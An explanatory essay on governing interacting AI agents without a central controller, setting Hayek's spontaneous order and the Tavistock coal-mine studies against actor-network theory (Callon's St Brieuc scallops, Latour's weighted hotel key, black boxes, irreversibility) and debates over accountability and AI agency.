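# Governing AI agents without a central controller: the sociotechnical view and its limits

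## What it means to govern without a central controller

Governing without a central controller means trying to get acceptable results from many participants when no single person, body or program can direct and stop them all. Markets, languages and road traffic work roughly this way, and people rely on them every day.

AI is a new case of governing without a central controller, because organisations now use AI systems that act on their own, and these systems have begun to interact with systems that belong to others. One family of ideas, *sociotechnical accounts*, comes from sociology and the study of work. It treats people, organisations and technology as parts of one system that shape each other. *Actor-network theory*, a controversial member of this family, explains order by tracing the ties among people and things.

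### Control and governance

*Governance* means shaping the conditions under which participants act, whereas *control* means directing each participant. A dispatcher who sets every van's route and departure time, and can call any van back, controls the vans. A traffic authority governs traffic by painting lanes, setting speed limits and timing lights, without knowing where anyone is going. In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek drew the same contrast between putting up signposts and ordering people to take a particular road. Essential Scholars' *Essential Hayek* (2022) explains that speed limits and traffic lights leave the destination and route to the driver.

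The line between governing and controlling is not perfectly clear, and real roads have both. A red light stops particular cars, though it applies to any car that arrives. A police officer who waves one lorry into a lay-by is controlling that lorry.

Governance can produce results that direct control cannot, but it doesn't determine the details. Hayek illustrates this with a crystal in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), a reprint of a 1964 essay. Nobody can build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time. A chemist can create the conditions in which one forms, but cannot choose where a given molecule will sit. Likewise, a road authority can make collisions rarer, but cannot guarantee that a particular stretch will be clear at a particular time.

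A traffic jam can form with no accident or roadworks nearby. Each driver brakes slightly because the car in front braked, and some way back the traffic stops. The jam is an *emergent outcome*, a result of many interactions that nobody could work out by looking at any one participant. Inspecting the cars one by one would turn up nothing wrong. Calling an outcome emergent doesn't mean it is good. De Florio (2014), in *Reflections on organization, emergence, and control in sociotechnical systems*, argues that emergence can be better or worse, and that organisations which loosen a strict hierarchy to improve it sometimes become harder to control and verify.

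### Hayek's spontaneous order

Hayek built the best-known defence of undirected order, and since it resembles the sociotechnical view from a distance, it helps to set out how it works. An *organisation*, in his terms, is an order that someone arranges according to a plan. A *spontaneous order* forms itself as participants adjust to one another. The argument for preferring the second, in anything as complex as a society, runs in three steps:

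1. Each participant knows circumstances that nobody knows in their totality.
2. General rules leave participants free to act on what they know, so the resulting order can be more complex than anything one mind could plan.
3. A command from the centre to one participant rests on less knowledge than the participant has, and it upsets the adjustments that others have already made.

Hence the advice to improve the rules and never to supplement them with isolated commands.

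Hayek qualified this argument. In *Reason and Evolution* and *Cosmos and Taxis*, two chapters of his later *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he allowed that a spontaneous order might rest entirely on designed rules, as long as nobody designed the resulting pattern. He also thought that only some rules would work. If everyone's rule were to kill or flee from whomever they met, behaviour would be perfectly regular but cooperation would be impossible. And he thought that in most circumstances an organisation has to enforce the rules, namely government, which he compared to a factory's maintenance squad. So even his case for undirected order includes a central body, though it enforces rules rather than assigning tasks.

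The third step looks like the weak one. An officer who diverts cars around a crash knows something the drivers don't, and the diversion helps them. Hayek's argument works where the centre knows less than the participants about what matters. That condition plausibly holds in a national economy, but much less obviously in a company that can log every message its own AI agents send.

Hayek's theory of spontaneous order differs from a sociotechnical account in two ways. First, it concerns people following rules. Its crystals and iron filings are analogies, and machines play no real part in explaining why one social order forms and not another. A sociotechnical account of a road would count the lane markings, speed bumps and brakes among the things that produce the order. Second, Hayek's theory includes a recommendation to leave the order undirected, whereas showing that order comes from interaction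 among people and things doesn't settle whether anyone should intervene.

### From the coal face to actor-network theory

The sociotechnical idea started in British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, was looking for working practices that might raise output without much capital spending. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Ken Bamforth, a research fellow and former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found an unusual arrangement in the Haighmoor seam. Mechanised mines normally used "longwall" working, in which supervisors coordinated large numbers of men who each did one narrow task. At Haighmoor, better roof control had made shorter coal faces possible, and the men had proposed their own way of staffing them. They worked in small groups, swapped roles and shifts, and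 managed themselves with very little supervision. Absenteeism was low and productivity was high.

Trist and Bamforth concluded that the same technology could be worked under several forms of organisation, and that performance depended on how well the social and technical sides fitted each other. A later comparison in Durham gave this idea firmer support. Self-regulating groups of 40 to 50 men worked a conventional longwall face, which had generally been thought impossible. Their output was 25 percent higher than on a comparison face that differed only in work organisation, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as high. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from one comparison and Trist championed the method.

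The Standard Motor Company in Coventry, which Seymour Melman studied in the early 1950s, also fitted the pattern. There, 12,000 workers had only 70 foremen, and the workers formed large gangs that negotiated their own operating rules. The foremen, in Trist's phrase, "controlled the boundaries of productive activities, not the people", which is close to a definition of governance.

But all of these groups worked under someone who could end the arrangement, and several times someone did. The coal industry's divisional board stopped the Haighmoor research because, according to Trist, it feared losing managerial power. Another manager had introduced autonomous groups in the East Midlands, but the conventional system returned within a year or two of a change of chairman and a new pay deal. The Tavistock studies support self-regulation under a central authority that holds back. They provide little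 evidence about how such groups would fare with no authority above them.

Later researchers looked beyond the workplace. Thomas Hughes and others studied large technical systems such as electricity networks. In the early 1980s, Michel Callon and Bruno Latour in Paris, with John Law and others, developed actor-network theory. They dropped the assumption that the social and the technical are two separate systems that need to fit together well.

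### AI agents and three arrangements

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions, without a person approving each one. The person or organisation that sets it to work is its *deployer*. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop in which a language model plans a step, surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the result returns to the model as new input. The software can also pause for human approval at chosen points, so an agent can be more or less independent.

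A *multi-agent system* is one in which two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. They may do so through messages, calls from one program to another, or a file they can all edit. Two scheduling assistants that keep changing the same calendar are therefore a multi-agent system, even if nobody meant to build one. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected systems were still rare, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. However, different staff members' agents could already interact through shared documents and codebases.

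How much anyone can govern depends heavily on who owns the agents and what they share. Three arrangements cover most of the ground:

- **Many agents of one deployer.** An insurer runs a claims pipeline in which every agent is its own. It sets their goals and permissions and can switch any of them off.
- **Agents of several deployers on one platform.** Buyers' and sellers' agents meet in an online marketplace. Each deployer governs its own agents, and all of them accept the platform's terms and use its infrastructure.
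- **Agents of several deployers with no shared platform.** Agents meet on the open internet. Nobody can set terms for all of them, and common standards exist only as far as deployers adopt them voluntarily.

These correspond to what Reid and colleagues call singular, federated and open governance, which they rank by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. (Their middle tier also takes in organisations that agree on shared rules among themselves, without a platform owner to write them.)

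Only the insurer is plainly a central controller. A marketplace operator is more like a road authority, because it can shut an agent out but can't direct what it does. Even the insurer has less control than it seems to, since being entitled to stop every agent doesn't enable it to foresee what they will do together. Agents act at machine speed, so a failure can spread before a person notices it. Agents that run from the same specification also share its flaws and may all fail together.

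### Accountability and its neighbours

When the joint result is bad, someone will want an explanation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the definition of accountability that fits this best. Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a minister before parliament. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish an agency, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. If no consequences are possible, Bovens considers the actor's explanation only a non-committal supply of information.

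This makes accountability narrower than transparency. A deployer that publishes every message its agents exchange is transparent, but it is accountable only once a particular body can demand an explanation and act on the answer. Bovens also separates accountability from control. He uses "control" more broadly than above, for any means of having power over conduct, including laws and financial incentives. Those can direct people in advance without anyone having to explain their actions. Accountability comes afterwards, although actors who expect questions may well behave differently beforehand.

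Three other notions often go by the same name. *Causal contribution* means having helped bring a result about. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a passenger who leaves the empty seat between two strangers on a bus may be a cause of their later marriage, but nobody will call that passenger to account for it. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which usually depends on what they knew, intended and were able to do. *Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty or a duty to pay under legal rules.

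After a pile-up in fog, causal responsibility, moral blame, legal liability and accountability can fall on four different people. The driver who braked first helped cause the crash but may have done nothing wrong. A driver further back was reading a message and is morally to blame. In some countries, the law makes a car's keeper pay for the damage even if the keeper was careful and at home at the time. And the head of the roads authority may have to explain to a parliamentary committee why the warning signs were off.

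The notions do depend on each other. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, who says that accountability involves, among other things, establishing facts and assigning causality. Assigning causality can fail when agents interact. Reid and colleagues point out that some outcomes have no single point of failure for an investigator to find, because no agent shows the behavior behind them in isolation. This goes beyond the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to work out who is responsible among many contributors.

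It is also unclear whether an AI agent could be the actor in Bovens's relation, since he had officials and organisations in mind. Cranefield and Oren think software agents could give and demand accounts, and they give the example of an invented earthquake to which several countries send robots. A supply robot arrives hours late. Its human operator questions it and learns that it ran into an uncharted hazard, and that its rules let it request a new aerial survey only if its map was at least a day old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance so that the drones can map more often. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for this.

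The story makes a good case that asking agents questions can improve the rules they follow. But it still depends on a central controller, an operator who can question every robot, override it and rewrite its rules. Reid and colleagues are more conservative. Dismissal and liability do not deter an agent whose identity is temporary, so they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, as a manager answers for staff.

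Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the interacting system because these failures don't break down into failures of individual agents. But a system of agents from a dozen deployers cannot appear before a forum or pay a fine. This leaves open what to govern, and who is accountable for the result, when order among agents comes from their interaction.

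## How actor-network theory explains stability

To govern an order that arises from interaction, it helps to know what keeps it in place. Callon, Latour and Law argued, mostly through case studies, that people and things hold one another in place and that this takes continual work. The study that gave actor-network theory much of its vocabulary concerns an attempt in the 1970s to farm scallops off the coast of Brittany.

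### Callon's three principles

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) opens by criticizing how other sociologists of science studied scientific disputes. They treated every claim about nature as open to question, but explained how the disputes ended by pointing to class interests or professional norms, as if nobody could question those. Sociologists disagree about classes and norms at least as much as physicists disagree about neutrinos, so these explanations rely on something just as uncertain as what they explain.

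Callon adopts three principles to avoid this. *Agnosticism* means the observer takes no side on the science or on what the participants say about themselves and each other. If it is unclear what the carmaker Renault wants from electric vehicles, the observer leaves it unclear. *Generalised symmetry* means using one vocabulary for the natural and social parts of a story. The sociologist David Bloor had already proposed explaining rival scientific views in the same terms, and Callon extends this principle to cover scallops as well as people. *Free association* means dropping any prior boundary between natural and social events and following whatever connections the participants make.

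Generalised symmetry is the controversial principle, since many critics object to treating people and things alike. Callon's version is more modest than it sounds, and he asks readers not to accuse him of anthropomorphism. Scallops may behave as they do because of their genes or a divine plan, but he is concerned only with their behaviour and how others interpret it. He therefore uses the term *actant*, taken from semiotics (the study of signs), for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others in a network do. A starfish is an actant because it eats larvae that others in the network need alive.

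### Four moments in St Brieuc Bay

The three French scallop fisheries were along the Normandy coast, near Brest and in St Brieuc Bay. Starfish, a series of hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the Brest fishery. The St Brieuc fishery had fared better, though its catch was also falling. One reason was that its boats stayed in port for half the year. Customers prefer scallops with coral, the bright roe, and St Brieuc's scallops lose theirs in spring and summer.

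At a conference in Brest in 1972, three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research, reported on a trip to Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae attached themselves and grew in shelter. The growers then sowed the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany, where the scallop was a different species, *Pecten maximus*. The local fishermen had only seen the adults that came up in their dredges.

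Callon calls what the researchers did next *translation*, the process by which one actant defines the roles of others, gets them to accept those roles and speaks for them. He divides it into four moments, which can overlap.

In *problematisation*, the three researchers defined the problem in a way that made them indispensable. In their reports, they gave each party a goal and an obstacle, and argued that nobody could get past the obstacle without knowing whether and how *Pecten maximus* larvae anchor themselves. By proposing to find out, the researchers made their research programme an *obligatory passage point* (a place, actor or procedure that others in a network must go through to get what they want), though at this stage only on paper.

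| Actant | Goal the researchers attributed to it | Obstacle | Part it was to play | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scallops | Survive and multiply | Predators | Anchor to the collectors as larvae | Larvae stopped anchoring |
| Fishermen | Protect their long-term income | Appetite for quick profit | Support the restocking of the bay | Fished out the protected young scallops |
| Scientific colleagues | Know more about scallops | No observations from the sea itself | Accept the finding that larvae anchor | Grew sceptical |
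| The three researchers | Advance knowledge and help the fishery | Everything hung on the anchoring question | Run the trials and speak for the rest | Faced doubts from their director and funders |

*Interessement* is the work of locking the others into these roles. Callon plays on the Latin *inter-esse*, "to be in between". A interests B by placing something between B and whatever else might claim it. To interest the larvae, the researchers hung fine-netted bags along lines in the bay. Water and larvae could flow in, but the young scallops could not get out and starfish could not reach them. The lines also kept them clear of the dredges. To interest the fishermen, the researchers met repeatedly with their representatives, showed them graphs of the shrinking stock and described the Japanese results. They also told their colleagues that the literature contained almost nothing about an animal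 of growing economic importance.

When interessement succeeds, the result is *enrolment*: the others take up their roles. Callon describes the researchers as negotiating with the scallops, a deliberately odd term that need not mean more than trial and error here. The researchers set out six lines, four of which worked properly until other things interfered, and adjusted the equipment after each result. Larvae anchored best in the inner bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the seabed. Straw, broom and vegetable horsehair made poor supports because they packed too tightly for water to circulate. The researchers' colleagues were easier to persuade. They accepted the numbers of anchored larvae, which never reached Japanese levels, provided that the researchers credited earlier work predicting that the scallops could anchor. The fishermen's representatives agreed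 without discussion.

*Mobilisation* concerns who speaks for whom. The researchers had dealt with only about a hundred larvae, a few delegates and the colleagues who happened to attend conferences. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes, since in both cases a few represent a large, silent mass. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and then into graphs, which were easier to move around than the animals. By November 1974, three men in a lecture hall in Brest could speak for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists without being contradicted.

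Then the arrangement failed. In the following years, the researchers put out their collectors and found them empty. They blamed the water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Meanwhile, the young scallops from the one good year were growing on a patch of seabed inside a protective concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, in the season when prices are highest, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. The fishermen had not voted against the plan or argued with their delegates. Callon's account ends with the researchers altering the collectors again and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

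The study explains well why the plan failed. The representatives' agreement had looked like agreement among everyone they represented, but on Christmas Eve it did not bind anyone. The study is less good at explaining the more durable arrangement that emerged later. Callon mentions that within ten years the bay had a certified body of knowledge, a community of specialists and an organised group of fishermen with privileges of their own. He adds in a note that by 1984 these fishermen were earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months. But he doesn't trace how a fishery that had raided its own reserve reached such a comfortable position, which is what someone interested in governance would most like to know.

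### Delegation and the hotel key

Much at St Brieuc depended on promises. In Latour's best-known example, a hotel manager reinforces a request that guests return their room keys by attaching a metal weight to each key.

Latour (1991), in *Technology is Society Made Durable*, describes a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk when they go out. Asking aloud persuades a few guests, and a written notice persuades some more. When the manager attaches a large, cumbersome weight to each key, nearly everyone hands it in. Latour gives no counts, since he means the example as an illustration.

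The manager has *delegated* the job, which means handing a task, or the enforcement of a rule, to a thing or another actor. Delegation changes the job. Guests hand in a weighted key because they want to be rid of an object that makes their pockets bulge, not really to comply with a request, and some of them may not be able to read the notice. Latour therefore says that the order has been translated, not simply transmitted. Delegation also changes how much the manager has to rely on anyone's good character. Esther Keymolen, a scholar at Leiden University, treats the key as a problem of trust and notes that the weight makes it easier for the owner to trust guests with it.

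Latour calls the manager's plan a *program of action*, and anything the guests do that defeats it an *anti-program*. If a guest breaks the ring that joins the key to the weight, the manager can switch to a soldered ring. A guard who searched everyone at the door might save every key but would probably drive the guests away, so at some point the manager stops adding devices and accepts a few losses. Each added device also makes the manager depend on something new. The manager now needs an inventor, and the inventor needs a supply of metal weights.

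In Latour's key example, the weight works alongside the manager's continued efforts: he still wants the keys back, keeps reminding guests and leaves the notices up. Latour adds a second version in which the weight fails. This manager puts up a few signs and decides that he has said enough. He then attaches the weights and stops bothering with signs or reminders. A few more guests comply, but he gives up in disgust, and guests now stroll around the city carrying weighted keys.

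### Why things make social order last

Latour concludes from cases like this that when a social relation is stable, it is because non-human things have been introduced into it. *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes*, a French translation of work by the geographer Jonathan Murdoch, opens with Latour's slogan for this idea, "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together".

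Latour's longer example is the Kodak camera, whose history he takes from the historian Reese Jenkins. George Eastman started by selling dry photographic plates to serious amateurs, who did much of their own laboratory work. In the mid-1880s he moved to film on a roll, but the film cracked and its quality disappointed the serious amateurs. In 1887 Eastman gave up on them and turned to people who had no laboratory and didn't want one. He sold them a 25-dollar camera with film for a hundred exposures, and his company did the developing. The market for such a camera did not already exist. Latour argues that the new amateurs and the new camera produced each other.

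By the end of the century, a person who wanted to take photographs had little choice but to go to Eastman, because his company had the factory, the sales network, the patents and the film. This power doesn't explain Eastman's success, because he lacked it through most of the dozens of successive versions of the project that Latour lists, and the business could easily have gone another way. Even after the camera had succeeded, problems with celluloid film pushed sales down in 1892 and 1893. Latour writes in his chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991) that "domination is never a capital that can be stored in a bank", and that people have to keep repairing and maintaining it.

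The general conclusion is stronger than these cases can support. Almost every human practice involves some object, so finding one in a stable practice is weak evidence that the object makes it stable. A better test would compare similar arrangements with and without the object, or keep the object and change the organisation around it. The Durham coal-face comparison did the second and found that organisation mattered a great deal, as it did for the manager who gave up. Equipment can make an arrangement much easier to maintain, but it doesn't maintain the arrangement by itself.

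### Black boxes and the size of actors

If people and things can hold a hotel's routine in place, perhaps they can hold a government in place too. Thomas Hobbes used the name Leviathan for a sovereign who acts for a whole multitude. In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, Callon and Latour (1981) ask how any actor becomes that large. They study how actors build their scale, rather than assuming from the start, as social theorists usually had, that individuals belong to one level and states, firms and classes to another.

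In actor-network theory, a large actor is a small actor that has closed many relations into *black boxes*, arrangements that others have stopped questioning and can treat as single units. A finance minister who changes a tax rate, for example, depends on registers, payroll software, inspectors and banks, and on an ordinary day doesn't have to argue with any of them. If the payroll offices stopped applying the new rate, the minister would have done no more than give a speech. Similarly, the three researchers in Brest were large actors for as long as they could speak for the whole bay, and they stopped being large when the collectors came up empty.

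On this view, a centre is an effect of the network around it. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, says that "big" means connected, not overarching. A head office is itself a small, local place where people compile accounts, forms and reports from elsewhere.

Central control can still be real. An insurer that runs its own AI agents, for example, can switch them off. But this ability consists of access rights, working servers, contracts and staff who answer the phone at night, and it disappears if enough of these fail. To find out whether a central controller could stop a group of agents, it is better to check these connections before the organisation chart.

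In an essay on laboratories, Latour (1999) asks readers to suspend their belief in a real difference between micro- and macro-actors, at least while they read the paper. This is easy to accept as a method, because observers then have to explain how a centre gained such a wide reach. The idea that there is no real difference is less convincing as a claim about the world, because a body that can stop everyone differs in an important way from one that cannot, however it got that power.

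Callon later called the closing of a black box *punctualisation*, meaning that a whole network comes to act as a single point in another network. For some purposes, an economist can treat the microcomputer industry as one box with known inputs and a known product. Boxes can also reopen. Callon observes that people often see a nuclear power station as a mere link between a generating company and its customers. That view became much harder to hold when the cloud from Chernobyl contaminated reindeer in Lapland and sheep in Wales.

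### Convergence and irreversibility

Callon also tried to explain how arrangements can be more or less stable. His chapter in Law's collection begins with *intermediaries*, which are whatever passes between actors and defines their relationship, such as a contract, a machine, a trained person or a sum of money. An employment contract, for example, defines who the employer and employee are and what each owes the other. Problems arise when someone rejects the definition, as when workers refuse the role that a machine's designer had in mind for them.

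*Convergence* is the degree to which the actors in a network fit together. It combines alignment and coordination. Alignment is the degree to which actors agree on how they define themselves, each other and whatever passes between them. Coordination comes from rules about who counts as an actor, who gets credit for what and who may speak for whom. Callon calls coordination weak when a network has only general rules, such as the law of the land, and strong when it also has local rules, such as a profession's system of certification.

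His example of a highly convergent network is a firm with an angry customer. The salesperson knows at once which engineer to call and how to describe the fault, and can also put the problem to a research scientist and get usable advice back from the laboratory. These people do different jobs and talk about them differently, but they don't have to spend time working out one another's roles.

Latour suggests checking whether an alignment will hold by comparing what one actor says the others want with what they say themselves. His example is a letter of August 1864 in which Louis Pasteur asked the French minister of public education for 2,500 francs to study fermentation in wine-growing country. Pasteur began with the value of French wine and a trade treaty with England, then presented his research as necessary for better exports. If the minister were worried about silk instead of wine, and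 chemists regarded Pasteur's microbes as a step backwards, Pasteur might never get the money, however well he argued. Somebody could have done the same check at St Brieuc by asking ordinary fishermen, and not only their delegates, what they intended to do about the reserve.

Callon proposes a more mechanical method, counting how often a given definition of the actors and their relationships recurs in the texts that circulate among them. This should work reasonably well for scientists, who publish constantly. It would have given no warning of the fishermen's raid on the reserve, because they said nothing beforehand.

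An arrangement is *irreversible* to the extent that people can no longer return to the point where it was one option among several, and that it shapes their later choices. Callon insists that irreversibility is always relative. People can tell how irreversible an arrangement is only when it is challenged, and in principle every arrangement can be reversed.

He thinks that resistance grows with the number and variety of ties. A skilled machinist needs a particular machine, the machine needs engineers with particular training, and the training course needs firms that use the machine. Anyone who wants to replace one of them has to renegotiate with all the others. Standards add to this resistance. Once plugs and sockets follow one pattern, people stop considering appliances that don't fit, and their choices become regular enough to measure and model.

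Callon says that in a fully convergent and irreversible network, actors have precise objectives and good information but practically no choice, because the network determines what they do. Where convergence and irreversibility are low, everyone is still bargaining, and he thinks an observer should tell the story in detail rather than reduce it to a few variables. A model fits well because the arrangement it describes is holding, so a good fit is weak evidence that the arrangement will continue to hold. Callon also acknowledges that convergence and irreversibility can decline catastrophically, as when a market collapses.

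A network can score high on one of the two measures and low on the other. At the Brest meeting in 1974, the participants were fairly well aligned, but hardly anything yet depended on the plan, and the fishermen could have abandoned it easily. The opposite can be true of a standard that everybody dislikes. Its users would all prefer something else, but none of them can switch alone without losing too much. Anyone who relies on an order among many participants should probably want to know whether agreement or the difficulty of switching keeps it in place, because a change of mind is a much greater threat to an order that rests on agreement.

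### Hughes's large technical systems

The historian Thomas Hughes approached the same problem through engineering. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the growth of electricity supply in the United States, England and Germany between 1880 and 1930. A supply system in his sense includes utility companies, banks and laws as well as generators and cables. Early on, a *system builder* makes these fit together. Thomas Edison designed lamps, generators and wiring as parts of one scheme, and calculated what the whole would have to cost to compete with gas lighting. Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, later built up Chicago's electricity supply, looking for customers who needed power at different times of day so that his expensive plant would not stand idle.

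As such a system grows, it gains what Hughes calls *momentum*. Investors have put money into it, engineers have trained for it, and manufacturers make equipment that is of little use for anything else, so they all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes did not think systems become autonomous, and he allowed that a big enough shock could change their course.

Momentum and irreversibility overlap a good deal, since both describe commitments that make alternatives harder to adopt. Latour praises Hughes's work on electricity for showing that the large structures of society are made of the same stuff as the small ones. But he dislikes any suggestion that an innovation can spread through society by itself. Unlike an object moving through empty space, a power grid needs maintenance crews and paying customers every day to keep going. Hughes would hardly have denied this, so he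 and Latour differ here mostly in emphasis.

Hughes and Callon differ more seriously over central control. Hughes's systems have identifiable builders, and he drew the limits of a system roughly where its operators' control ends. For Callon, an element lies outside a network if including it would reduce convergence, and nobody needs to control the elements inside.

Callon's definition allows for order without a controller, but his and Latour's main examples look more like Hughes's. St Brieuc has its three researchers, Kodak has Eastman and the hotel has its manager. In each case somebody is trying to organise everyone else, and the story follows that person's successes and failures. Critics have often called the approach managerial or Machiavellian for this reason. Latour thinks they are wrong, because actor-network theory is also about how anyone comes to be an actor in the first place.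 That may answer the critics, but these examples of how a centre forms and can fall apart don't include a stable order among parties whom nobody was trying to organise. That is the case that matters most for agents that meet on the open internet.

### Stability as upkeep

Actor-network theorists claim that stability takes ongoing work. An arrangement lasts only while some combination of people and things keeps it in place, and it fails if they stop or enough of them drop out. The theorists do not claim that networks regulate themselves well. By 1999 Latour regretted the word "network", partly because people who wanted to modernise everything had made it a slogan against rigid institutions. They used it to mean instant access to information that arrives unchanged. Latour had meant something closer to the opposite, a chain in which each step alters what passes along it, as when the manager's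 request became a weight in a guest's pocket.

Hayek recommends leaving an order alone. Callon and Latour do not, and their method would not support such advice. Latour calls actor-network theory a crude method for learning from actors, and denies that it explains why they behave as they do. Callon admits that the link between how the larvae anchored and what happened to the fishermen became visible only after the event. In *A Sociology of Monsters*, Latour says one can predict how actors will respond to an innovation only in the cases that interest him least, where the black box has already closed.

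Actor-network theory gives a person who has to govern a network a useful list of things to inspect: who speaks for whom, whether the people they speak for would agree, which objects enforce the rules, and who maintains those objects. It does not provide a forecast, and critics doubt that it can assign power or blame. It also has no standard for telling a good order from a bad one. Callon's own examples of local rules that strengthen coordination include the formation of cartels. A price-fixing cartel whose members all know their parts and would lose too much by leaving would score highly on both convergence and irreversibility.

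## Whether AI agents can do the work of durable things

The hotel manager's weighted key works partly because its metal weight stays the same from one guest to the next. Organisations now give AI agents jobs that clerks, paper forms and ordinary software used to do, such as buying supplies or approving refunds. Whether an agent can help keep an arrangement stable, as the weight does, depends on what kind of actor it is and how much it changes.

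### What makes something an agent

In actor-network theory, an actant is anything that makes a difference, so almost anything can act. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes Latour's complaint that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a door-closer or a cat could. An AI agent that orders towels meets this definition of an actant, but so does the supplier's catalogue. The definition helps an observer decide what to look at, but it doesn't explain how the two differ.

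Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, describes a standard view that ties agency to mental states such as beliefs and desires, and so denies it to AI systems. This conclusion also requires the premise that AI systems have no such states. John Searle argued for something close to this premise. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces correct Chinese sentences by following English instructions for handling the characters. The person understands none of the sentences, so Searle concluded that following rules for symbols doesn't amount to understanding. Philosophers still disagree about the argument. A hotel whose AI purchasing agent overspends doesn't need to settle the debate, because it faces the same bill whether or not the agent has mental states.

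Campedelli prefers an approach that goes back to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who judge agency by observable behaviour. They ask how far a system interacts with its surroundings, operates without an outside trigger, and adapts. An AI agent does all three to a greater degree than a door-closer, which interacts with a door but does nothing until someone opens it, and works the same way every time.

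Campedelli adds three dimensions of AI agency to this. The computational dimension is a system's capacity to make decisions and carry out plans without continuous instruction. The social dimension is its capacity to change the relationships around it, which he says requires no consciousness or intent. The legal dimension concerns whether it could have rights and duties. AI systems currently have no legal personhood, so Campedelli mostly describes how hard it becomes to trace blame to a user, owner or programmer.

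Timaite and Castelle think all talk of agency as something a system has is a mistake. In their view, people attribute agency to one another, and doing so involves treating someone as answerable. They borrow a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which has two parts:

- **Flexibility** covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react.
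- **Accountability** covers whether others praise or blame the behaviour, whether the actor has a right to it, and whether the actor has a duty to do it.

Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of an AI agent from the 1990s. All six included control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability, namely an expectation that an agent will return a favour. They chose definitions they considered exemplary, so the count illustrates a tendency but doesn't show how common it was.

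They also see a commercial motive. If the public believes that "the agent" did something, the company that built it can seem uninvolved. They warn of "agency washing", in which companies use legal personhood for AI agents to avoid liability for their own products. Their argument is about incentives, and it would take court cases or inquiries to show how often the tactic works. But the worry is plausible and applies to actor-network theory too. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to things can deflect attention from the people who have power over them.

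Timaite and Castelle go too far when they call it nonsensical to say that an AI system's agency is increasing. A deployer can count how many actions a system takes between human approvals, and has good reason to. The count doesn't determine who is responsible for those actions, which is the point Timaite and Castelle most want to protect.

### The dispute over symmetry

Critics attacked generalised symmetry, Callon's rule of describing people and things in one vocabulary, well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) compared sociologists of science to people playing chicken, in which players dash across a road in front of speeding cars and the last to cross wins. They argued that each sociologist was daring the others to give up more of their ordinary assumptions. Their targets included Callon's study of scallops and Latour's essay about a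 door-closer.

Collins and Yearley objected that Callon, who was not a marine biologist, had to rely on the researchers he was studying to know that the scallop larvae had stopped anchoring. They concluded that treating things as full participants in the story gives scientists and engineers back the authority to say what things do, which sociologists had been trying to examine. They wanted to keep people at the centre and explain how people come to agree about scallops.

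Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, understood their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism, the idea that nature settles disputes, and technical determinism, the idea that machines dictate how people live. (The title refers to the University of Bath, where Collins's group worked.) They replied that their critics could only explain an event from the side of nature or from the side of society, and had to keep switching between the two. They wrote that "either we alternate between two absurdities, or we redistribute actantional roles". They wanted a vocabulary that does not decide in advance which participants matter, and were not asking for scallops or door-closers to be treated as people. According to *Mangle of Practice*, Steve Woolgar represented a third side in the argument, reflexivity, which is the demand that sociologists turn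 their doubts on their own accounts.

Collins and Yearley's objection has some force for AI agents, because anyone describing what a purchasing agent did has to rely on records that usually belong to the developer or the deployer. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for these records. Timaite and Castelle note that a model's explanations are easy to get, but that their relation to its earlier outputs is doubtful.

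Still, observers of AI agents have an advantage over Callon, who couldn't rerun the events in St Brieuc Bay in the 1970s with different collectors. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, point out that researchers can change an agent's prompt, replay an interaction and compare the results. Outsiders can therefore check some of the developer's claims themselves if they have access to the same version of the model.

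Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that an artefact's effects do not depend entirely on how people interpret it, since a ten-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot bridge whatever anyone believes. Woolgar had argued that even facts this obvious are social accomplishments and could change. Brey accepts that every observation involves some interpretation, but he sees no benefit in questioning facts such as the height of the bus.

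He argues against Callon and Latour that a single vocabulary loses important detail. People resist physical force by disabling or modifying the device, but they resist a symbol by producing a rival one. A vocabulary that treats force and symbols alike cannot express this difference. It also cannot describe humans as responsible or oppressed without applying the same words to things.

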